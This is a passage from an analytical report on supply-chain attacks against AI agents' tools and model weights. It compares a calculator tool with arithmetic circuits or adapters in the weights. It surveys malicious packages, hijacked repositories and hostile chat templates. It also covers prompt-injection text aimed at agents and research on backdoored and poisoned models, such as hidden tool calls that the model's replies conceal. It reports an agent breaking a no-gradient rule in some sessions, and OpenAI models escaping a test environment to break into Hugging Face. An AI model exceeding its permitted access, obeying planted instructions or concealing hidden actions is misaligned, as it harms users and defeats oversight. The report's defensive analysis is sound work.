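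An AI agent can write weights as a compiler does, but less predictably. The instructions in *Don't Train It, Write It* forbade using gradients or numerical optimizers on the weights. In 13 of 55 sessions, the agent broke the letter of this rule by using a gradient method to set some design constants, though it never fitted weights to the answers of task examples. Its adders solved every problem in the final test, but the agent warned in its session reports that they can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each add up to nine, because a carry must then pass through too many columns. Random test numbers rarely produce such a run, but someone who knew of the flaw could choose numbers that do.

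#### Entries that were there anyway

The loader, the program that reads a checkpoint into memory, is part of the attack surface even before any computation moves into the weights. Some designs make it run additional code. The checkpoints in *Don't Train It, Write It* come with a Python file that describes the modified layers, and the user has to permit the loader to run it. The company would then have replaced a third-party Python package with a third-party Python file. However, all the sessions in the project's second stage used an identical file, across five tasks and two model families, so a single review could cover many functions.

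Sah's merged checkpoint needs no extra code, but it takes up 13.55 gibibytes of memory on the graphics processor, compared with 6.83 for the original Granite. Sah also offers a "sidecar" version that stores only the circuit's nonzero weights. It needs 7.89 gibibytes but depends on a separate runtime file. The memory savings give the company an economic reason to rely on extra code again.

Settings in the inference software, which carries out the forward pass, can change the sum when a compiled circuit does the addition. With a Python tool, they can affect how the model copies the numbers but not how Python adds them. Sah found that compressing the circuit's weights to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory, broke it. A compiler option that speeds up arithmetic by approximating it also broke the circuit, because an inactive circuit then no longer outputs exactly zero. When the software omitted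 the marker that normally opens a text, Granite's circuit answered only 71.9% of 32 test prompts correctly, while Qwen's answered all of them correctly.

Whoever administers the inference server can therefore disable the function without changing the checkpoint, so the file's hash will still match. An administrator could also do this by accident.

### The argument that the weights need trust anyway

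Putting the calculator into Granite's weights seems to add nothing to what the company has to trust, which would make the ledger unnecessary. The company already has to trust the weights because they determine everything the agent writes, including how it uses a calculator's answer. If the weights are malicious, a trustworthy calculator won't protect the company.

If IBM trains the function into Granite itself, the entries for the tool disappear and no new party replaces them. The function comes from the same developer, in the same checkpoint, through the same hub. IBM may use new training data, but the company already depended on IBM's choice of data. The same holds for a rented closed model if its provider trains the function in.

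But a company can't count on the original developer to supply the function it needs. If Granite did arithmetic reliably, the company wouldn't be looking for a circuit or an adapter.

The argument fails when a third party has added the function. The company trusts a particular file from IBM, which gives it no reason to trust a file from someone else. In form B, the third party supplies the entire checkpoint, not only the circuit. A circuit like Sah's barely disturbs the original model, but the company has only the third party's word that the checkpoint adds such a circuit and nothing else. In form C, the company keeps IBM's checkpoint, but the adapter changes the model's calculations and can affect any text the model produces, not only sums.

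In defense of the argument, the stranger also had plenty of power in form A. A Python package runs code on the company's machine, where it may be able to read files or steal passwords, and its output enters the agent's context. An ordinary package with full access to the machine may well be more dangerous than an adapter that contains only numbers. But that only justifies exchanging one risk for another, and the original claim was that there is no new risk. The company can also run the package in a sandbox, whereas the adapter has to run inside the model that decides which invoices to pay.

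## How agents' tools have been compromised

Since September 2025, attackers have used several of the entry points listed in the calculator's ledger against real tools. They have published fake tools under names that users trusted, stolen publishing access to genuine packages, changed packages after people had begun to rely on them, and written text that misdirected the agent. Several attacks combined two of these methods.

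### Impostor packages

In September 2025, a developer using the alias phanpak published postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own MCP server on npm. The package was a copy of the genuine library until version 1.0.16, which added one line of code, according to The Hacker News (2025).

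That line sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Such emails can contain password reset links, invoices and customers' messages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the first upload to September 15 and the altered version to September 17. Postmark says the impostor first built trust over 15 versions, which took two days if both accounts are right.

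Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, though this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of vulnerable and malicious open-source software, dates from September 26, nine days after the altered version appeared.

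Koi Security, which found the package, points out that an agent couldn't have noticed the theft, because the tool sent each email and reported success. Someone who compared the code with the original library would have seen the extra line at once.

In March 2026, a cruder impostor appeared, an npm package called @openclaw-ai/openclawai that posed as the installer for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) describes how the package tricked victims into entering their system password, then collected saved credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and message history. The package also installed a program that gave the attacker lasting remote control. Palas's team at the security company JFrog identified it while it was still live.

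Impostors have also appeared in marketplaces for skills. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, the malicious part of a skill was often plain text recommending a terminal command that, when the user ran it, downloaded software that stole passwords. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc* reported 341 malicious skills, and its later *OpenClaw Supply Chain Attack* reported 1,184. Both counts are secondhand. The total may have grown because attackers kept uploading skills or because researchers kept finding older ones.

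OpenClaw responded by having Google's VirusTotal service scan new uploads, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch of malicious skills in June, two of which carried password stealers for Macs. In August, the security research group Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Some of those downloads may have predated the malicious code.

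### Stolen publishing rights

An attacker who publishes a fake tool has to persuade people to install it, while one who can publish under the genuine tool's name reaches its existing users, including all those whose software updates automatically.

#### Postman's MCP server

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected 17 npm packages belonging to Postman, a company that makes software for testing web services. One of the packages was Postman's official MCP server. A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud searches an infected machine for secrets such as access keys, and if it finds a token for publishing packages, it infects the packages that the token can publish. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) confirms that the version of the worm in Postman's MCP server stole tokens.

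Postman noticed unusual activity in its npm account. According to *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025), the infected packages appeared at 9:00 p.m. Pacific time on November 23. Postman withdrew 13 of them at 2:11 the next morning, and the last were gone by 3:30. The worm reached no customer data at Postman itself. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Chehab attributes this to the separation between the company's systems.

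NowSecure (2025), a company that had installed some of the packages, learned on November 26 that the worm had taken data from its build systems, two days after the packages were gone. Across all its victims, the worm exposed an estimated 400,000 secrets in 30,000 public code repositories, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025). The timing was probably deliberate, since the worm struck shortly before npm's deadline for revoking an older type of publishing token, as the security company Aikido notes.

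#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives developers a single way to call hundreds of language models, so it often runs on machines that hold the keys to many paid services. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known flaws. On March 19, an attacker with stolen credentials replaced 76 of the 77 published versions of Trivy's add-on for automated builds with malicious ones. According to Datadog Security Labs, these searched the build machines' memory and files for credentials. Five days later, the attacker used LiteLLM's publishing token to upload two altered versions of the library to PyPI.

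The compromised versions of litellm stole cloud credentials, login keys and the secrets of Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. People noticed quickly only because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that after the company raised the alarm, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". Trend Micro argues that better-written malware would have gone on stealing unnoticed.

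Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a window of about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert from the English health service, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, three hours after that start time. The longer figure fits the other timestamps better. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, almost half an hour after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with pinned dependencies, were not affected.

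#### Four more campaigns in 2026

LiteLLM was one of many compromised packages. On May 11, attackers poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages within about five hours. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions, including versions of the model developer Mistral AI's official libraries and of Guardrails AI, a library for checking models' outputs. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) reports that the malicious Mistral release on PyPI had no counterpart in the project's public source code. Checking for one would have given users reason to suspect the release.

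On June 8, a related campaign hit packages for machine learning and computational biology. StepSecurity lists ensmallen, a library for machine learning on graphs, among the compromised packages. The malware in ensmallen ran silently as soon as a program imported the package.

The August wave began with two packages for storing and caching data, keyv and cacheable. Endor Labs (2026) had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by August 4 and called those numbers a minimum. This worm also targeted coding agents directly. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11558* (2026), it left instructions in the settings folders of Claude Code and of the editor VS Code, so that opening an infected project would run the malware. In October, The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported a variant of the worm in another package.

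#### MemTensor

MemTensor develops an open-source memory system for agents. On September 23, 2026, an attacker published altered versions of its Python package and of a plugin that connects OpenClaw to its memory service. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker changed MemTensor's code repository so that its automated release process gave the attacker the publishing tokens. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) reports that the changes came through a maintainer's account.

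The altered plugin launched a hidden program whenever the agent started up or recalled a memory. The program searched for credentials to cloud services, code repositories, package registries and the model hub Hugging Face. On each recall, the plugin also passed the user's prompt to the program. Because the malware ran during the plugin's normal operation instead of at installation, a check of the installation scripts alone would have missed it.

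林 dates the uploads to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. Four security companies reported the attack. By the time The Hacker News covered it that day, PyPI had quarantined the Python package, but npm still offered the altered plugin, so the exposure on npm lasted longer than the three and a half hours of uploads. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, but the two in between were clean, so an auditor who opened one of those would have found nothing wrong.

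#### The false Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's coding agent to an editor, on the servers that the code editor Cursor uses to distribute extensions. The attacker needed no access to Anthropic, the extension's original publisher. Anthropic had not published the altered copies, and they were never on Open VSX, the registry from which Cursor takes its extensions.

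Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. The key leaked, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding agents' sessions. A few records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal services and found the credential for the extension servers, which distribute agents' software.

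The altered extension collected details of the user's machine, such as its name, network address and the folders in use. It also tried to set up a permanent remote login, but according to Cursor's *Security notice*, this failed on most machines because of errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights. The extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Cursor credits its monitoring systems with detecting the wider intrusion. The company withdrew the altered extension as soon as it identified it.

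### Updates from a trusted author

Some attackers already have the right to publish the software they compromise, so they don't need to steal access. The best-known example, the XZ Utils backdoor, predates the current generation of agents' tools. XZ Utils is a compression library included in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan helped with it for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and released two versions containing a backdoor in February and March 2024. The backdoor could give whoever held the matching key control of a machine through its remote login service.

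About five weeks after the first of these releases, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking roughly half a second too long. He published his findings on March 29, 2024, before most stable Linux distributions had adopted the new versions.

The attackers behind postmark-mcp and the cloned skills followed the same plan but waited far less time before adding malicious code. Users had trusted an impostor from the start, but the early versions would have passed any review because they contained nothing malicious. A company's approval of a tool therefore covers only the version it reviewed, and an installation that always fetches the latest version can run code the company never reviewed. Pinning an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have kept out the malicious change, although the company would still have been trusting a stranger's code with its email.

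### Hostile text

In the cases above, attackers mostly relied on code. An agent also acts on text, so an attacker can use text to exploit the agent's own permissions.

In July 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-10736* (2026) listed memtry-cli, an npm package that installs an MCP server. One of the server's tools returns a prompt telling the agent to search the user's home directory for chat histories, résumés and other personal documents. The agent can do this with the file access it already has. This case is less clear-cut than the others because the tool is named memtry_onboarding, and a product that builds a profile of its user might make similar requests. But a user who installs the package has not necessarily agreed to a search of their personal documents.

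Hostile text can reach an agent without coming through a tool. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an instruction file that the security company Forever Security reported in October 2026. The file turned up in a Downloads folder and was meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. An agent that reads files can come across such instructions during any task.

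The plain-text skills on ClawHub targeted people instead. The agent only passed on the advice to run a command, and the user had to run it. The advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tool results are a mild form of the same tactic.

### How soon anyone noticed

People usually discovered the large compromises of genuine packages within hours: about three for LiteLLM, six for Postman and 11 for the Claude Code extension. Those times are only partly encouraging, because these attacks were easy to notice. A worm that republishes hundreds of packages is conspicuous, many people watch popular packages, and the LiteLLM malware crashed its host.

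Quieter attacks go undetected for longer. The altered postmark-mcp went at least several days before Koi reported it, and the XZ backdoor lasted about five weeks. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023 and that came to public attention in October 2026. The record excludes attacks that nobody has found, so typical detection times are probably longer than the published ones.

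A few hours can be enough for the attacker, because malware that steals credentials does so within minutes of starting. Withdrawing the package doesn't undo the theft, so the victim has to replace every key the malware could have read, as NowSecure's late discovery illustrates.

None of these attackers falsified a result. Postmark-mcp still delivered emails, and MemTensor's plugin still recalled memories. Attackers may find credentials more useful than wrong answers, because they can sell credentials or use them to reach the next victim. But wrong answers would also be harder to detect. A calculator that returns the wrong total for one supplier wouldn't crash a machine, contact an unfamiliar server or publish packages, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to falsify results.

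### What the malware databases count

News reports mostly cover famous victims, so a database of malicious packages should give a better idea of scale. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the main public one, and OSV republishes its records. Each record's identifier has a year and a number, and the numbers appear to run roughly in order. Postmark-mcp was number 47,604 of 2025, and Postman's MCP server, two months later, was number 190,909. In 2026, the numbers had reached only 4,445 by May 20, 10,736 by July 16 and about 11,600 in August.

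Taken literally, these figures mean more than 143,000 new records in two months at the end of 2025, then fewer than 12,000 in the first seven months of 2026. Attackers are unlikely to have slowed down that much. One bulk report of near-identical packages, or a block of skipped identifiers, could produce such a jump. The identifiers also cover every kind of malicious open-source package, and only a small part of those are agents' tools.

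The database has other biases that matter for judging the risk to agents:

- It lists packages, not incidents. One worm can generate hundreds of records, while a single altered line that copies thousands of emails generates one.
- Some records turn out to be mistaken or disputed. OSV's *MAL-2026-4445* (2026) accused a memory plugin for OpenClaw of reading the user's Claude Code credential, and OSV withdrew the record after six days. A count that ignores withdrawals is too high.
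- Records can arrive late. The one for Postman's MCP server appeared five hours after Postman had removed the last infected package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1071* (2026), on a package from the June campaign, followed the attack by a month.
- Some cases are in a different series. The LiteLLM compromise has a record in the Python advisory database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), so counting only the OpenSSF identifiers can miss cases, while adding the two series together can count some twice.
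- A remote MCP server may have no package to list. If its operator starts returning false or hostile answers, there may be no file for anyone to examine.

A company therefore can't use the totals to estimate how likely its calculator is to be compromised, but they do show that malicious packages are common enough to plan for.

### What a function in the weights would have escaped

None of the five main targets did work that a model's weights could take over. Postmark-mcp sent email, while Postman's MCP server and LiteLLM connect to outside services. MemTensor's packages keep memories between calls, and the Claude Code extension runs an agent that edits files. A company that had moved every function it could into its model would still have needed these tools or similar ones, and would have been just as exposed.

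The benefit of moving a calculator is that it removes one more package in which the same thing could happen. Most of the malware had little to do with its host's purpose. It took credentials and files that it could reach because it ran with the user's permissions, and it would have worked equally well inside a package that adds numbers. For the invoice company, the effect of the move depends on the route:

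| Route | What the company escapes by moving the calculator | What remains or takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor package | A fake calculator package | A fake checkpoint or adapter under a trusted name |
| Stolen publishing rights | A malicious release of the calculator or its dependencies | A malicious upload through the weights publisher's account |
| Update from a trusted author | Automatic updates to the calculator | A malicious new version of the weights, if the company installs it |
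| Hostile text | The calculator's description and results | Text from every other tool, file and invoice |

When computation moves from a tool into model weights, the first three routes remain open through whoever supplies the weights, unless the company makes the weights itself. Only the tool's route for hostile text closes without an equivalent replacing it, though the agent's other tools can still return such text.

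The company can prevent credential theft more simply by running the calculator in a sandbox without passwords, files or a network connection. Malware in the package would then have had nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The tools in these incidents could not have worked under such restrictions, because an email sender needs access to the emails and a gateway to paid models needs their keys. The incidents are therefore a much stronger argument for isolating a calculator than for moving it into the weights.

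Moving computation into the weights would also leave the company dependent on ordinary software packages. A company that runs Granite on its own machines needs inference software, which has its own dependencies, and the June campaign targeted the kind of library people install for machine learning. Malware that arrives this way runs on the same machine as the model, where it may be able to read or replace the checkpoint.

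Credentials stolen from one supply chain can give attackers access to another. The MemTensor malware looked for Hugging Face tokens as well as npm and PyPI tokens. An attacker who has a Hugging Face token with upload permission can replace a model's files, much as the attackers replaced packages, and the next person to download the model would receive the altered weights from the genuine account.

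## How model weights can be compromised

News reports call a model "malicious" for three different reasons. The weight file may contain malware, the repository offering it may be fake or hijacked, or the weights themselves may produce hostile behaviour. Malware attacks the computer that opens the file, even if the model never runs, while hostile weights are only numbers and have no effect until it does. A fake or hijacked repository can deliver either. The invoice company could encounter any of these when it downloads a checkpoint or an adapter, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

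### Files that run code

Software must convert a model into a sequence of bytes before anyone can store or share it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long done this with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a pickle file as a series of instructions that the loader follows to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions can run any Python code, so loading a stranger's pickled model can run code the stranger put in it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns users about this.

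Attackers have uploaded models that run harmful code when loaded. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine, as soon as someone loaded the file. In February 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models that did this. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* reports that an unusual form of compression hid them from Hugging Face's scanner.

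The safetensors format removes this danger because its loader copies numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file. A header lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the loader rejects a file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). PyTorch has also been safer since version 2.6, because its loading function now accepts only weights and other safe types by default, according to Hive Security.

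Neither change protects a user who lets the loader run Python files that come with the weights, which the modules from *Don't Train It, Write It* require. A company that gets used to allowing this for calculators may also allow it when the files contain malware.

Popular models still depend heavily on pickle. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in about 44.9% of them. Pickle was the only format available for 21% of the models, including 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded. *DITTO* (2026) looked only at popular new repositories and found pickle files in 9.3%. The samples differ too much to measure a decline, but they suggest newer models use pickle much less. Still, monthly downloads of pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a study that *PickleFuzzer* cites.

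Scanners flag far more files than anyone has shown to be malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are warnings, not confirmed malware. *DITTO* gives a more detailed breakdown for 8,859 pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned:

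| Label from Hugging Face's scan | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

A warning on a third of all files is hard to act on, and a "safe" label isn't a guarantee, since the scanner missed the models ReversingLabs found. Refusing pickle files altogether is simpler. If the company accepts only safetensors files and never lets the loader run code from the repository, it blocks this route without having to judge anyone's intentions.

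### Programs and instructions around the weights

A model file can be dangerous even if loading it doesn't run arbitrary code. GGUF is the usual format for models that people run on their own computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The software that runs the model runs the template in a restricted environment, where it normally can't reach the operating system. But the template can still add text to the model's input that the user never sees.

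On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files, from two publishers. In three of them, the template could add hidden instructions for an agent to download and run a script. The other two files contained a trojan in a section that loaders ignore. The trojan gives an outsider remote control of a Windows computer. The publisher of these two files later changed their templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that started the trojan.

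The five models had 2,428 downloads between them. That is an upper limit on the number of people affected, despite the "victims" in Düzgün's title, because one person can download a file several times or never run it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. A copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another model distributor, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy by its hash, which matched the malicious original's.

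In all five cases, the known harm was outside the learned weights, and Düzgün's software can rebuild such files without changing any weights. The 2021 experiment EvilModel showed that malware can also be stored in the weights themselves, but it is still a program that something else has to extract and run, not a behaviour of the model.

Safetensors doesn't protect against a hostile template, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file. In form B, the company would get the template from the stranger who merged the circuit into Granite. In form C, it can keep IBM's template and take only the adapter's weights, which is a small advantage.

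Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This low rate applies only to tampering with GGUF files still online on the day of the scan. It doesn't cover models Hugging Face had already removed, hostile pickle files or bad behaviour in the weights.

### Impostor repositories

Attackers on model hubs borrow trusted names, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. In March 2026, a repository disguised as Alibaba's Qwen2 contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no real weights. It had been up for three days and had 108 downloads when halaali198 (2026) reported it in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it by then, though some hadn't finished.

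A bigger case followed in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed the repository's instructions ran a script that, on Windows, installed a program to steal passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

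HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had auto-generated names that followed one of two patterns. HiddenLayer also found that another account held six related repositories whose names suggested popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. An attacker can fake the download counts that a company might reasonably use to choose among arithmetic adapters.

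Impersonation continued in the autumn with a mass substitution of models on Hugging Face, reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network, and people who thought they were running Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for the attacker.

In November, an AI agent published a fake version of Meta's Llama that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes a report by JFrog. The malware could run if a user let the loader execute the repository's Python files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published another fake, which had no weights and drew no warning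 from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A fake without weights can't add, so a user would soon notice that something was wrong. By then, the malware may already have run.

### Hijacked names and uploads

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and its title, and many programs download models using only those two names. When an author deletes an account, someone else can register the account name and publish a different model under the same title. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face.

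Two cloud services still offered some models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered the abandoned account names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell. When they deployed these models through the cloud services, they gained access to the machines running them. They later removed the malicious code.

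Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that anyone could claim. Some still worked normally, because Hugging Face redirects requests for a model that has moved to a new owner. If the old owner's account is gone and an attacker claims its name, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's model. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking them. They demonstrated the risk but didn't report any criminal use of the technique.

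In form B, if the stranger later deletes the account, another stranger can also take over the name from which the company downloads its calculator and substitute a different one. Pinning the download prevents the substitution.

An attacker can also replace a model while its owner is uploading it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Vertex AI that made this possible. According to VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison*, an outsider with no access to the victim's project could have swapped the model during upload to Google's servers, then run code where Google served it. Google released the permanent fix on April 15, 2026. Even a company that built its adder in-house and never used a public hub could have had the file replaced this way.

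The hub is a target as well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Matsuoka reports that the models obtained credentials with permission to change source code. Hugging Face's forensic check found no unauthorized changes to its public models, datasets or packages. If OpenAI's models had replaced a popular checkpoint, users would have received the replacement under the right name from the right account.

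### Hostile behaviour in the weights

A model's weights can make it misbehave even when its file is in a safe format, comes from its real publisher and has a harmless template. Researchers have learned about this mainly from models they corrupted themselves.

The best-known early experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code unless a trigger was present, and then to write code with exploitable flaws. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to Matsuoka's summary. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones, and later safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training, so the experiment showed that a developer could make such a model, not that an outsider could.

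#### A small number of documents

Outsiders can sometimes influence training without access to the developer's systems, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. The volume of text would be a defence if an attacker had to supply 1% of it, because poisoning a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens would then mean publishing billions of tokens.

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They poisoned the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size, while 100 generally weren't. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

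The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Adding correctly for most suppliers and wrongly for one is a much more complex behaviour and might need many more examples. The largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a lot of clean data dilutes a little bad data. The risk of poisoned training data applies to all three forms of the calculator, since the agent runs on Granite in each and IBM can't have read every document in Granite's training data.

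#### Hidden tool calls

An agent's secret actions may be harder to notice than gibberish. In BadAgent, an early test of this, researchers fine-tuned models that operate computers, browse websites and shop online. According to Matsuoka, the agents took the attacker's chosen action more than 85% of the time when the trigger was present, and never on clean inputs. In most of these experiments, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so an outsider who could add only a few examples might not have succeeded.

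In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a publisher who controls all the training and releases the finished model publicly. The company faces this kind of publisher when it downloads an adapter from a stranger. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to make an extra tool call under certain conditions while carrying out the user's request.

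The poisoned models made the hidden call on at least 99.6% of the requests meant to trigger it and on at most 0.6% of ordinary ones. At the most predictable output setting, none of their replies to the user mentioned the call. When the original models were shown the same call in a conversation, they mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models learned this omission from training examples in which the reply didn't mention the call, although the training didn't separately reward the omission.

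In 161 further training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. Models never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly learned it from about 1,000. As in Souly's experiments, the share of poisoned data didn't predict whether the attack succeeded. The threshold was higher than Souly's, which is consistent with the behaviour being more complicated, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

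Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed that the larger model was poisoned, because its average score over 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. The smaller model lost about six points, which a buyer might attribute to fine-tuning. Alignment benchmarks didn't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either, but the study's three other detection methods did.

*SilentCall* applies directly to form C because it trained the behaviour with LoRA adapters. An adapter that adds numbers perfectly could therefore also request payments through the agent's other tools, and the host cannot easily distinguish these requests from legitimate ones.

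An agent whose own weights are intact can still be led into harmful actions by a compromised model that supplies its input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognition models to alter transcripts in certain cases. The hidden behaviour appeared in 90.2% of the intended cases with one model and 97.0% with another, with false positive rates of 1.7% and 0%. When separate, unmodified agents acted on the altered transcripts, they carried out a harmful action in up to 87.5% of cases. A company that moves document reading or transcription into a downloaded model may therefore reopen the route for hostile text that it closed by removing a tool.

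### Changing finished weights

An attacker who can write to a finished checkpoint can add a backdoor without training the model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to edit backdoors directly into three small networks. All five succeeded on the simplest network, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three.

Compressing a model can also bring out hidden behaviour. Researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after conversion to GGUF's smaller number formats, so testing the original doesn't establish that the compressed version is safe. Compression also breaks Sah's circuits, which gives a company that compresses a model to save memory another reason to test it again.

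Weights can change after the software has loaded them. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, and accessing one row of memory very frequently can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used it on an Nvidia graphics processor in an attack they named GPUHammer, and ruined the accuracy of image recognition models. The checkpoint on disk stays the same, so comparing its hash with the publisher's does not detect the change.

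A single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, which is more likely to break the model than to let an attacker control its output. The attacker also has to run a program on the same hardware, so the attack mainly threatens companies that share graphics processors with strangers. Moving a calculator tool's function into the weights doesn't create the risk of bit errors, since the tool's memory can suffer them too, but it does move the function to a graphics processor, where error correction may be off.

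### No confirmed case in public use

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker putting a behavioural backdoor in the weights of a model that people were using. The reported attacks on model hubs involved ordinary malware, false repositories or hostile templates. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a narrower case, a complete attack in which a hidden condition spreads to many agents and later causes coordinated damage, and found none. His main examples of backdoors in weights are all experiments, and he warns against treating successful experiments as evidence of a real campaign.

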